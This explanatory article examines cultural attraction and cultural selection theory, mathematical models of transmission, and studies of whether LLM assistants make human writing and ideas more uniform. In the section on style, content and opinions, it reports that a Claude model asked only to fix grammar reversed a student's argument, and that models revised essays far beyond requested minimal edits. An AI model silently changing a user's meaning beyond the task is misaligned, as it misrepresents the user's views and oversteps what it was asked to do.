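# Cultural attraction theory and whether AI assistants homogenize human beliefs and values

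## What cultural attraction, cultural selection and homogenization mean

Cultural attraction theory tries to explain how ideas, practices and texts keep a recognisable form as they pass from person to person. Its supporters think that people mostly rebuild what they learn from others instead of copying it, and that culture stays fairly stable because many people rebuild it in similar ways. The main rival account gives cultural selection the larger role. On that account, people copy fairly faithfully, and some versions spread because more people choose them. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers developed both accounts with things like folktales, tools and religions in mind. AI assistants, meaning products built on large language models (LLMs) that answer questions and draft or edit text, are a new case for this dispute because a great many people now use the same few systems to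 produce or revise what they write.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how people and AI models revise the same drafts. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models, then placed every version on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much farther and in roughly the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. The models' versions ended up in a part of the map where no student's essay lay, and they varied less than the students' versions. Whether this is selection, reconstruction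 or some of each depends on how those terms are defined, and researchers have not always agreed on the definitions.

### Selection and reconstruction

A cultural variant is one version of a socially transmitted idea, practice or text, such as one telling of a folktale, one recipe for a stew or one draft of an argument about cars. How finely to divide variants depends on the question. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) points out that some tellings of Little Red Riding Hood have a fox as the villain and others a bear. They count as the same tale for someone studying the plot, but not for someone studying how local animals get into stories. So a body of texts can become uniform at one level of detail while staying varied at another.

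Cultural selection is change in a population's culture that occurs because people adopt or copy some variants more often than others. The variants themselves stay the same, and only their frequencies change. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) gives the example of baby names, which parents choose from those already in circulation and pass on intact. Researchers in this tradition describe several biases, meaning departures from random copying. Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it is, such as a tool that works better or a story that stirs the emotions. Prestige bias is a preference for copying people of high standing. Conformity means adopting the majority's variant more often than its share of the population would predict, so that if 60 per cent of a group use some greeting, more than 60 per cent of newcomers take it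 up. If an AI assistant offers three openings for an email, a user who keeps the one that reads best shows content bias, while a user who keeps one because the assistant seems to be an authority shows something close to prestige bias.

People reconstruct an idea when they build their own version of it from what they have seen or heard. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe a student taking notes from a lecturer who misspells a word. The correct spelling survives because the student writes it instead of copying the lecturer's mistake. Fidelity, or how closely an output resembles the input that prompted it, depends on the learner's goal. A child learning to tie shoelaces does well to imitate closely, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe from the start.

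Convergent transformation is change during transmission that tends in the same direction regardless of who does the transmitting. Heintz (2018) gives an example in *Cultural Attraction Theory*. Christine makes her boeuf bourguignon too salty and teaches the recipe to Pierre. He shares his community's taste for less salt, so he makes a less salty stew. Anyone else in the community would probably have changed the dish the same way.

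Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Culture without copying or selection* that selective biases make some content more likely to be passed on, whereas convergent transformation makes content more likely to change in particular ways. Convergent transformation therefore produces new variants, and it can change a population in which everyone starts from the same variant. Selection needs existing variety to work on. In the self-driving essay experiment, the revised essays lay in a region where no student's draft did, so selection among the drafts could not have put them there. But the experiment covers only the assistant's part of the exchange, since no student decided whether to keep the result. A real user might accept a rewrite whole, choose among several, or rework one into another version.

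Cultural selection and cultural attraction are easy to define but hard to tell apart in practice. For example, some versions of a folktale are easier to remember than others. A selectionist will say that a new teller who has heard several versions copies the memorable one. An attraction theorist will say that memory shapes the version the teller builds, whichever version the teller heard, so that tellings cluster around a memorable form. Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber describe both explanations in their 2024 entry on cultural attractors in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and accept that memory may influence both which version a teller copies and how the teller reconstructs it.

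A variant's rise in frequency doesn't show whether selection or attraction caused it. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, cites a study that attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to selection, though it had shown only that the regular forms became more common. Comparing what each person received with what they passed on provides better evidence. Researchers often do this with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant receives the previous participant's output and passes on their own version.

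### From Sperber's "epidemiology" to a truce

Sperber, an anthropologist, sketched the theory in a lecture in 1984. By Heintz's account, he was guided by a comparison with medicine, in which explaining the spread of a belief requires psychology just as explaining an epidemic requires knowing what the disease does inside a patient. He developed the theory more fully in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. The book argued against the view, which Sperber associated with Richard Dawkins, that culture consists of units ("memes") that compete and replicate themselves with occasional variations. In *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, Sperber (1996) answered that imitation and communication transform what they pass on, and that exact replication is the limiting case of zero transformation. Near certain points in the space of possible variants, transformations are small and tend to cancel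 out, so the result looks like copying even though nobody is copying.

Attraction theory already had a more serious rival than memetics in the mathematical models of Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985), which used tools from population genetics without assuming that culture behaves like genes. Boyd and Richerson included a process called guided variation, in which people improve on what they have learned. Some later authors equated this with attraction, but the match is imperfect because guided variation starts with a faithful copy that the learner modifies afterwards, while attraction theorists think the transformation happens during the learning itself. In 2002, Joseph Henrich and Boyd published a formal model in which selection alone decided the outcome. Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural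 evolution* that this result depended on treating attraction as deterministic, and that if it is only probabilistic, both attraction and selection affect where a population ends up.

In 2014 Claidière and colleagues argued that selection is a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi objected that "attraction" in this sense covers any directional change in culture. They preferred a narrow sense, limited to transmission that is mainly reconstructive, and placed selection among faithful copies at the other end of a continuum. Only the narrow sense is useful for the question of AI assistants, because if selection is a kind of attraction, there is no point in asking whether attraction or selection explains why people's writing grows more alike.

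The dispute has since become less heated. Philosophers now speak of a "Paris school" of attraction and a "California school" of selection, and Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, argues for explanations that combine the two. In their 2024 entry, Claidière and Sperber report general agreement that both processes may in principle shape culture, and say the remaining dispute is about their relative importance and how they fit together. They also suggest that one could unify the approaches by treating faithful copying as a limiting case of attraction, an idea Sperber put forward in 1996.

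### Attractors and what produces them

An attractor is a point in the space of possible variants around which transformed variants cluster. It is a statistical pattern and does not cause the clustering. Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare it to a centre of gravity or a life expectancy, which usefully summarise many facts without causing any of them. Even a very typical telling of Little Red Riding Hood is not itself the attractor.

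Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four meanings of "attractor" in use: a pattern in how individuals transform variants, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that is growing in relative frequency, and an equilibrium at which a population settles. All four coincide when attraction is the only process at work, but they can differ when people also prefer to learn from certain others. For example, learners may tend to shift whatever they learn toward one form while the population clusters around another, because the people everyone chooses to learn from have that form. From here on, "attractor" means a point around which variants cluster because of how individuals transform them, so a variant that has merely become common does not qualify. An attractor's position is where repeated transmission converges, and its strength is how quickly the starting variant stops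 affecting the result.

Critics have argued that the theory is circular because it explains why a variant is common by calling it an attractor, and a variant counts as an attractor because it is common. Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that people once said the same of "survival of the fittest", and that biologists avoid circularity by showing independently which feature gave an organism which advantage. Attraction theorists must likewise identify factors of attraction, the causes in minds or their surroundings that make transformations tend in one direction. The reply succeeds where someone has identified such a factor. Saying that AI-assisted prose "drifts toward an attractor" describes the drift without identifying its cause.

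Colour terms illustrate two kinds of factor behind cultural attraction. A child hears people call various things "red". According to Claidière and colleagues, human colour perception shifts the child's understanding of the word toward a focal red that other people also find salient, rather than leaving the child to fix on the first example or average them all. "Crimson" and "indigo" have no such support from perception, and their meanings vary more from speaker to speaker. Perception is a psychological factor, but other factors are ecological. For example, the amount of ultraviolet light and how close people live to large bodies of water may affect whether a language settles on a separate word for blue or one word for both blue and green.

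Dry stone walling, the building of walls without mortar, is the ecological example in Claidière and Sperber's entry. Each stone has to be fitted differently, so imitation and instruction teach a learner only part of the technique. Gravity and the shapes of the stones determine much of the rest, which helps explain why the technique is found around the world and has lasted so long. Gravity acts everywhere, but the supply of granite or limestone varies by place, and this variation helps explain regional styles. People also create some factors of attraction, such as literacy and measuring tools. An AI assistant would be another human-made factor, a recent one that is partly in the user's surroundings and partly in the user's thinking.

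### Why an assistant's outputs may cluster

Developers first train an LLM on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train it further on sample instructions with good answers, and usually also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts it toward answers like those human raters preferred. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) see pressure toward uniformity throughout this process. They argue that the training text over-represents English-speaking and well-off populations, that prediction favours common continuations over rare ones, and that the feedback stage reduces variety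 of style. However, a model that had learned its training text perfectly, and drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities, would produce rare phrasings about as often as people do. The loss of variety therefore has to come from imperfect learning, from settings that favour the likeliest tokens, or from the later training.

Raters' choices during training are a kind of selection, since they favour some of the model's answers over others. The trained model then applies the resulting tendencies to every draft it receives. Selection during development can therefore create a factor of attraction for the people who later use the model.

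### What counts as homogenization

Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people's outputs or views. It is easy to confuse with a shift of everyone in one direction, because the same assistant could cause both. Imagine five people who rate a policy 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating is 5, and the average difference between any two of them is 4 points. If an assistant moves each person up one point, the average rating rises to 6 but the average difference is still 4, so opinion has shifted without homogenizing. If the assistant instead moves everyone halfway toward 5, the ratings become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average rating is still 5, but the average difference has halved to 2.

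This is why the revised essays' large shifts in the same direction do not by themselves show homogenization. If every essay had moved the same distance in the same direction, they would have ended as far apart as they began. The essays also became less varied, but that is a separate finding. A shift that leaves variety unchanged can still matter a great deal, for instance if millions of people come to favour the same policy, but it is a problem of influence and requires different evidence.

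The comparison also has to be between people. An assistant might give writers ideas they would not have had alone, but give everyone the same ones. Each person's range would then widen while the differences between people shrink. Attractors also do not guarantee a uniform population. If local factors differ between two language communities, for example, each may become more uniform while the gap between them does not narrow.

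Style, content, opinions and values can each become more uniform. Style is how something is said, including wording, sentence structure and tone. Content is what is said, including the claims, reasons and examples. An opinion is the position a person holds on a question, and a value is something a person treats as important when forming opinions, such as safety or convenience. One of these can change without the others, and an edit aimed at one may also change another. One student in the self-driving set had written that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A Claude model, asked only to correct grammar, returned a sentence in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. That changed the essay's content but not necessarily the student's opinion of self-driving cars, and it was even less likely to change how much the student cares about road deaths.

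Texts are direct evidence of style and content only. To learn about opinions and values, researchers have to ask people, preferably when the assistant is no longer writing for them. Texts are also only indirect evidence of epistemic diversity, the variety across people in beliefs, evidence, methods and ways of reasoning. Sourati and colleagues see variation in expression as reflecting deeper cognitive and social differences, and on that view a loss of stylistic variety may signal a loss of variety in thought. But they also report that LLM-generated text makes it harder to infer an author's characteristics from the writing. If so, uniform prose is weaker evidence that people think alike when assistants do most of the writing.

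## Mathematical models of selective copying and of reconstruction

Cultural selection and reconstruction both happen when one person learns from another. Whether a whole population becomes more uniform depends on what happens when many people do this repeatedly, which is hard to predict by intuition. Mathematical models show that a tradition can be lost despite careful copying, and that it can survive even when everyone alters what they learn. Models also show how each process would affect variety and what evidence it would leave, but they cannot establish which process is at work among people who use AI assistants.

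### A pull toward one point

The simplest model of reconstruction fits on one line. Suppose that emails differ in how formal they are, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that someone reads an email at position x. The email they write in turn has the position

x' = (1 − a)x + am

where m is the attractor's position and a is its strength, a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0, people copy perfectly. If a is 1, they write an email at m whatever they have read.

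If m = 50 and a = 0.3, an email at 90 leads to one at 78, and an email at 20 leads to one at 29. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 49, because each round multiplies every gap by 0.7. Variance, a standard measure of variety, is the average squared distance from the mean, so each round multiplies it by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After five rounds, less than 3 per cent of the original variance remains.

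A uniform shift, such as everyone making their email 10 points more formal than the one they read, doesn't change the gaps between emails, so the variance stays the same. A pull toward m also moves the average, unless the average is already at m. A researcher who measures only the average therefore can't tell a pull from a shift.

The equation leaves out chance. If people also make random errors, the pull removes some variance in each round while the errors add some, and the variance settles where the two balance. With a = 0.3, it settles at about twice the variance that one round of errors adds, so even a fairly strong attractor leaves some variety. If each person keeps returning to a personal m instead of a shared one, their emails end up about as varied as those personal values, which is one reason to measure whether different AI models settle in the same place.

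### Stability without copying or selection

In *Culture without copying or selection*, Alberto Acerbi and three colleagues simulated a similar pull in two dimensions and compared it with selection. They scattered 100 items at random over a square with axes running from −1 to 1. The axes could stand for any two features, such as the length and width of an arrowhead. In every round, the program replaced all 100 items with new ones, each made from one old item, called its input.

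The program can choose inputs in two ways. Under random sampling, every old item is equally likely to be chosen. Biased sampling models selection, with the centre of the square as the best design. The program draws two old items and uses the one closer to the centre.

The program can also alter the input in two ways. A random transformation represents copying with errors, and moves the new item a short distance in any direction, up to a maximum of k. In a convergent transformation, if the input is a distance d from the centre, the new item lands between 0 and 2d from the input, usually roughly towards the centre. The farther the input is from the centre, the more the new item can differ from it.

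The researchers measured how far the population's midpoint shifted over time and how widely the items were spread around it. Homogenization is a decrease in that spread. The researchers give political polarisation as a case where the spread changes although the midpoint may not.

Their Model 1 compares pairings of sampling and transformation. Random sampling with small copying errors looked stable over short periods, but over thousands of rounds the midpoint wandered, even when k was as low as 0.01. This is drift, or change due to chance in what people copy and which errors they make. Biased sampling prevented it. So did convergent transformation, even though every item was equally likely to be an input and nothing in the rules favoured faithful copying. Both the spread and the movement of the midpoint fell toward zero and stayed there.

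Model 1 shows that a tradition can last without faithful copying or selection, though many researchers had assumed that it needs at least one of them. Shared tendencies to transform things in one direction are enough, wherever they exist. The model does not show that real traditions last because of convergent transformation, since the researchers put the attractor at the centre themselves.

People presumably copy some things and reconstruct others, so Model 2 includes both processes. Sampling is random, and each transformation is either convergent or a random copying error. The probability that it is convergent is 1 − d^α, where d is the input's distance from the centre (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and α sets how common convergence is overall. When α is 0.1, this probability is about 7 per cent at d = 0.5 and about 37 per cent at d = 0.01.

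The population settled at the centre, and convergent transformations were more common when copying errors were small. Accurate copying strengthened the pull by keeping the descendants of items that had come near the centre close to it, where further convergence was likely. This result depends partly on the formula, which makes convergence more likely near the centre, and the researchers note that other formulas might suit particular cases better. But it seems generally true that when copying has no direction of its own, even an occasional push in a consistent direction can decide where a population ends up.

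### Two signatures

The final state of a stable and uniform population is not enough to tell which process produced it, but how the population reached that state may be. In Model 3, the researchers started all the items close together near one corner of the square, about 1.1 units from the centre, and tracked how they moved.

Under biased sampling with k set to 0.1, the population moved slowly toward the centre. No item can be more than 0.1 from its input, so reaching the centre takes at least about eleven rounds, and the average distance between items and their inputs stayed about the same throughout. Under convergent transformation, the first new items were far from their inputs, and the population moved most of the way to the centre almost immediately. After that, new items closely resembled their inputs. Fidelity was therefore roughly constant under selection, while under reconstruction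 it was low far from the attractor and high near it.

Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares this kind of fidelity to that of a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If someone keeps feeding the copies back in, they will eventually get a black sheet, and from then on the machine will copy perfectly. A visitor who arrived then would think the photocopier worked. Similarly, people may seem to copy a story very well because it has already taken the form they would give any similar story.

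Experiments in which people learn and pass on invented languages show this pattern. Each learner's version differs a good deal from the previous one while the language is unstructured, but much less once it has developed structure.

The second signature is the effect of population size. The researchers ran the simulation with 10, 100 and 1,000 items and counted the rounds until the midpoint almost stopped moving. Population size didn't affect this number under convergent transformation, where each item's move depends only on its own input. Under biased sampling, larger populations settled faster because they are more likely to contain an item already closer to the centre.

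A formula from Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, shows how strongly size can matter when people choose whom to copy. Suppose that N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in a group. A typical attempt falls short by an amount L, but the attempts vary by an amount S, so a few lucky learners outdo their model. The average skill of the group then changes in each round by

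−L + S(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If L is 5 and S is 1, a group of 50 loses about half a unit of skill per round and a group of 200 gains almost 0.9. The break-even point is about 83 learners. The learners in this model transform what they learn, and mostly for the worse, yet size still matters because they also choose the best model. An effect of population size is therefore evidence that selection plays some part, and it does not rule out reconstruction.

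The fidelity signature appears only when a population starts far from where it will settle. If convergent transformations were small, a reconstructing population would move slowly toward the attractor, much as a population under selection does. An early jump followed by high fidelity is therefore better evidence for reconstruction than slow, steady movement is for selection. Applying either test to AI assistants would require records of what users received and what they then wrote.

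### Counting what each variant produces

Points in a square suit variants that differ by degree. For variants that fall into distinct types, Claidière and colleagues proposed the evolutionary causal matrix, a table with a row for each type that exists now and a column for each type in the next round. Each cell contains the average number of items of the column's type that one item of the row's type adds to the next round.

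Their main example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. Suppose that everyone starts with a Latin-sounding "dah-ta" and that "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. The researchers chose these numbers for illustration:

| Each utterance now | "dah-ta" added next round | "day-ta" added next round |
|---|---|---|
| "dah-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each utterance leads to 5 more with the same pronunciation, so neither pronunciation is copied more successfully than the other. But people who hear "dah-ta" often say "day-ta", and the reverse is rare. Even if only one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta" at the start, its share rises to 86 per cent within 40 rounds and stays there. "Dah-ta" remains at 14 per cent because its speakers keep saying it.

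Under selection, the outcome depends on the diagonal cells of the table, where a type produces more of itself, whereas in the "data" example it depends on the other cells. If each item of type A adds 4 more of type A, each item of type B adds 5 more of type B, and almost nothing changes type, then B takes over because it reproduces faster.

A matrix can also represent types that help or hinder one another. Suppose each item adds one of its own type and removes a tenth of an item of the other type. A population split 60 to 40 then moves to about 62 to 38, and the majority keeps growing, much as it does under conformity. If each item instead adds a tenth of an item of the other type, the split moves to about 58 to 42 and eventually becomes even. The researchers compare this to a two-party system in which each party drives some voters to its rival.

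Claidière and colleagues present the matrices as a rough sketch. One limitation is that the user has to list every type in advance, so a matrix cannot show a population moving into a region where no variant existed before.

### Weak selection among strong attractors

Henrich and Boyd granted that attractors are strong and showed that selection could still decide the outcome. They were arguing against the claim, which they attribute to Sperber and other anthropologists, that strong attractors overwhelm selection.

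Henrich and Boyd use the example of beliefs about the Moon, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the Moon is a conscious being with moods and aims, and at 1 it is a big rock that obeys physical laws. Someone could hold a mixed view, for instance that physics governs the Moon's path while its colour expresses its mood. Henrich and Boyd assume that mixed views are harder to think, so a person who hears one tends to infer something closer to one end. Views below a dividing point move toward 0 and views above it move toward 1, each by the same rule as in the pull equation. People with views closer to 1 also attract slightly more learners, perhaps because they are more successful.

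Henrich and Boyd analysed this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a trait's average value in a population into two parts. The first part, selection, measures whether people with higher values of the trait get more learners. The second, transformation, measures how far learners' values differ, on average, from those of the people they learned from.

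When the pull is strong, transformation dominates at first. In their simulation, each act of learning halved the distance to the nearer attractor, so within a few rounds nearly everyone held one of the two pure views. After that, the pull changed almost nothing, because nearly every view was already at an attractor. The view of the Moon as a rock then prevailed because it attracted 5 per cent more learners, although only about 40 per cent of the 200 simulated people had started on its side of the dividing point. The stronger the attractors, the more accurately an ordinary model of selection among discrete types predicted the result.

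A small copying advantage can make a rare type common if it lasts. Suppose 10 per cent of a population holds some type and people copy it 10 per cent more readily than the alternative. The ratio of holders to non-holders grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the type's share is about 11 per cent after one round, 50 per cent after 23 rounds and 93 per cent after 50.

In this example, two people picked at random start with an 18 per cent chance of holding different types. That chance rises to 50 per cent by round 23 and falls to 13 per cent by round 50. Selection for a rare type increases variety before reducing it, whereas a pull toward a single point reduces variety from the first round. Researchers who stopped measuring halfway could wrongly conclude that selection increases variety in the long run.

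Henrich and Boyd's result requires at least two attractors. With only one, transformation moves everyone toward the same attractor, so selection has no variation to act on. Their other example suggests that several attractors are common in practice. Most sharecropping contracts in Illinois split the harvest either equally or two to one in the landowner's favour, probably because simple ratios are easy to think about and remember. Within a community nearly everyone uses the same split, even though land quality varies widely.

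The result also depends on selection favouring one of the attractors. Acerbi and Mesoudi, summarising Claidière and Sperber's reply, ask what would happen in a society where the most admired people held a mixed theory of the Moon. Learners would select those people to learn from, but would reconstruct what they heard as one of the pure theories. The population would end up at whichever attractor lies on the same side of the dividing point as the admired theory, and hardly anyone would hold the admired theory itself.

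Henrich and Boyd also answered the objection that traditions cannot survive inaccurate learning. With two possible beliefs, learners might mistake one for the other 20 per cent of the time. If each learner has a single teacher, a belief that 80 per cent of people hold drops to 68 per cent in one round and soon approaches 50. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common, the errors largely cancel out. In a population where everyone holds the same belief, only about 2 per cent of learners then get it wrong. This conformity also preserves differences between groups, since two groups that start with different majorities can keep them even in the same surroundings, but it tends to make the minority belief within each group rarer.

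### Laboratory evidence for selection

Models with invented numbers can only show what is possible. *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* (Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues, 2014) fitted a model to real people's choices, using drawings from an earlier experiment with four groups of eight. Participants had to convey 16 concepts, such as "theatre", "microwave" and "Brad Pitt", by drawing on a shared digital whiteboard without using words. They played in pairs and changed partners until they had played with everyone in their group.

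Each group began with several signs for most concepts and used fewer as the game went on. The average number of signs per concept fell from 4.2 in the first round to 1.6 in the seventh. In one group, people first drew a television, a shower, a heart, or a bar of soap together with a musical note for "soap opera". By the fourth round, all eight members were drawing soap, a note or both.

Tamariz and colleagues then asked what kind of learner would make these choices. Their model allowed for a preference for one's own earlier signs or for a partner's, a preference for one particular sign over its rivals, and a 2 per cent chance of inventing a new sign. There were 16 concepts in each of four groups, which gave 64 histories to explain. They could not distinguish 28 per cent of these from drift, and the other 72 per cent could be explained only with some bias. The typical participant seems to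 have kept their own sign until they met a better one, and then switched.

The researchers identified the preferred sign in each history by finding which one made the model fit best, so calling that sign "better" needs some independent support. Other experiments with the same drawings provide it. Newcomers recognised the final signs faster and more accurately than the original ones, and found them easier to remember and quicker to draw.

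This is good evidence against pure chance but weaker evidence against reconstruction. The model had a term for random invention but none for convergent transformation. The researchers also sorted the drawings into types before fitting the model, so a sign that everyone gradually simplified in the same way would count as one type that people copied. However, the four groups settled on different signs for the same concepts. Selection from whatever each group happened to invent easily explains this difference, whereas a single strong attractor for "soap opera" would have drawn the groups toward the same picture.

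Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that had directly compared the two processes. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas used stories that were disgusting to varying degrees. In one version, participants read a story and retold it to the next person, so they could transform it. In another, they chose which stories to read and pass on but could not change them. More disgusting material did better in both versions. Selection appeared to have the larger effect, since material low in disgust disappeared completely when people chose among stories but partly survived when they retold them. However, both processes worked in the same direction, so the experiment could not show which would prevail if they conflicted.

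Even a detailed record can leave it unclear whether a change came from selection or transformation, because the answer may depend on the unit counted. Suppose that one person knows three stories and another learns two of them word for word. This is selection if we count stories, since two survived unchanged and one did not, but transformation if we count people, since the learner's repertoire differs from the teacher's. Morin had this problem in his research on Renaissance portraits, in which sitters increasingly looked straight at the viewer. Painters may have copied the most successful portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze, or they may have adopted their elders' style and altered it. Morin concedes that he cannot tell from his data which happened.

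### Whether "attraction" covers too much

The matrices intensified an older disagreement about terminology. Claidière and colleagues use them to define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. This definition covers both types that spread because people prefer to copy them and types that people keep reconstructing. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this broad sense of attraction "extended". They object to its breadth and argue that it adds little, because researchers had already modelled prestige, conformity and similar processes under the name of cultural evolution. They also equate the narrow sense with Boyd and Richerson's guided variation.

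Morin disagrees with them about guided variation, which assumes that people use one process to learn from others and another to work things out for themselves, so that more of one means less of the other. He thinks medieval scribes are a counterexample. Many of the errors in their manuscripts began as corrections. A scribe who saw a word that looked wrong would use knowledge of the language to restore what the author had presumably written. The same process sometimes preserved the original text and sometimes introduced a new error.

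Scott-Phillips and colleagues make a similar argument about theory. Selectionist models usually treat faithful copying as the source of stability and other forces as the source of change. Attraction theorists think the same transformations produce both stability and change, depending on where a variant starts, as in the photocopier analogy. Scott-Phillips and colleagues add that many selectionists want to know how culture helps people adapt to their surroundings, while attraction theorists want to know why cultural items take the forms they do, whether or not those forms are useful.

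These replies show that attraction theory makes a distinctive claim about how people learn, but they do less to justify the extended definition, which Scott-Phillips and colleagues keep. In *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, Buskell objects to how broad this definition is. The possible factors of attraction that Scott-Phillips and colleagues list range from a football team's knowledge of its own weaknesses to the rotation of the Earth, which influences what people mean by "day". These are all real causes, but the theory offers little guidance on which of them to examine in a given case. Buskell argues that in practice its supporters mostly test ideas about universal features of the human mind, and that these ideas come from evolutionary psychology rather than attraction theory.

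### Hybrid explanations

Lewens also rejects the extended sense, and he proposes that the two narrower ideas explain different things. He takes his model from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how organisms' growth makes some variations likely and others nearly impossible. Natural selection then acts on the variations that arise. In culture, attraction would explain which variants a community readily produces, and selection would explain why some people or variants have more influence on what others learn.

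His example is the ship's compass. Suppose that design B works better than design A and is easier to understand. People who see a B can work out how to build one without copying it step by step, so B spreads by reconstruction. Now suppose that an even better design, C, is easiest to discover for someone who already knows how to build B. The more people who can build B, the likelier it is that one of them will discover C. If each builder has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent with ten builders and 63 per cent with a thousand. Biologists explain the gradual improvement of eyes in much the same way, except that natural selection, rather than reconstruction, makes each improved design common.

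Improvement does not always require many people. In 1875 Thomas Edison received a translated report on a telephone built by the German inventor Philipp Reis. He quickly sketched several alternatives, using an earlier device of his own and an idea from the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Lewens counts this as cultural change that builds on earlier work, but he sees no role in it for the spread of a successful design because so few people were involved.

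Hybrid cases are also a problem for the Price equation, which requires a clear distinction between how many offspring something has and how closely they resemble it. This distinction is easy to make for deer, but not for a compass whose maker drew on dozens of earlier ones. That compass has no particular parent, so nobody can say how many offspring each of the earlier compasses had.

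## What AI models produce alone and when they rewrite one another's text

An assistant is most likely to make its users' writing more alike if its own answers vary less than theirs would have. Researchers can check this without studying users, by asking many models the same question many times. They can also feed a model's output back into a model, in a chain, and compare the input with the output at each step. Researchers can seldom make that comparison with records of human culture, so chains of models are well suited to measuring an attractor's position and strength.

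### Many answers to one question

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is

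(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each list. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise phone cases.

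But 0.1 is a very low baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, whoever wrote them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original data, which Jiang's team shared with them for 43 of the models. They selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Among all same-request pairs in the original study, 61 per cent scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but their answers score above 0.8 only two or three times as often as pairs with different ideas, a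 much smaller gap than the original baseline suggested.

The time metaphors were the original paper's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 of them and saw two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor in their 43-model set compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90 per cent of the answers, weaving in 3 per cent, and many other images in fewer still. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. When they told newer models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for product ideas. Prompts that asked for creativity made single ideas more novel, but ideas from different models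 remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by paying people online to write metaphors, but they suspected that AI had written most of what they received and discarded it.

### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. One is to list unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork. Another, called forward flow, is to start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the first that comes to mind after the last. The third is to list ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. They measured the distance between two sets of answers as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a higher number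 means more variety. For the main comparison they used seven models, each from a different company, so that similarities between related models would not inflate the result.

| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward flow | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, and slightly more original on two of the three tests. The difference appears only when one compares answers across a group, so a person who sees a single answer from an assistant can't notice it.

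Similar formatting could make models look more alike than they are, for instance if they all begin each use with a verb ending in "-ing". Wenger and Kenett therefore repeated the first test using only one-word answers, which halved the gap between models and people from 0.28 to 0.14. Demanding bold and novel answers in the prompt, and promising $200 for the best score, raised the models' average distance from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure. Five versions of Meta's Llama were on average about as far apart (0.441) as models from different companies (0.445), so people who use several assistants may not gain much variety.

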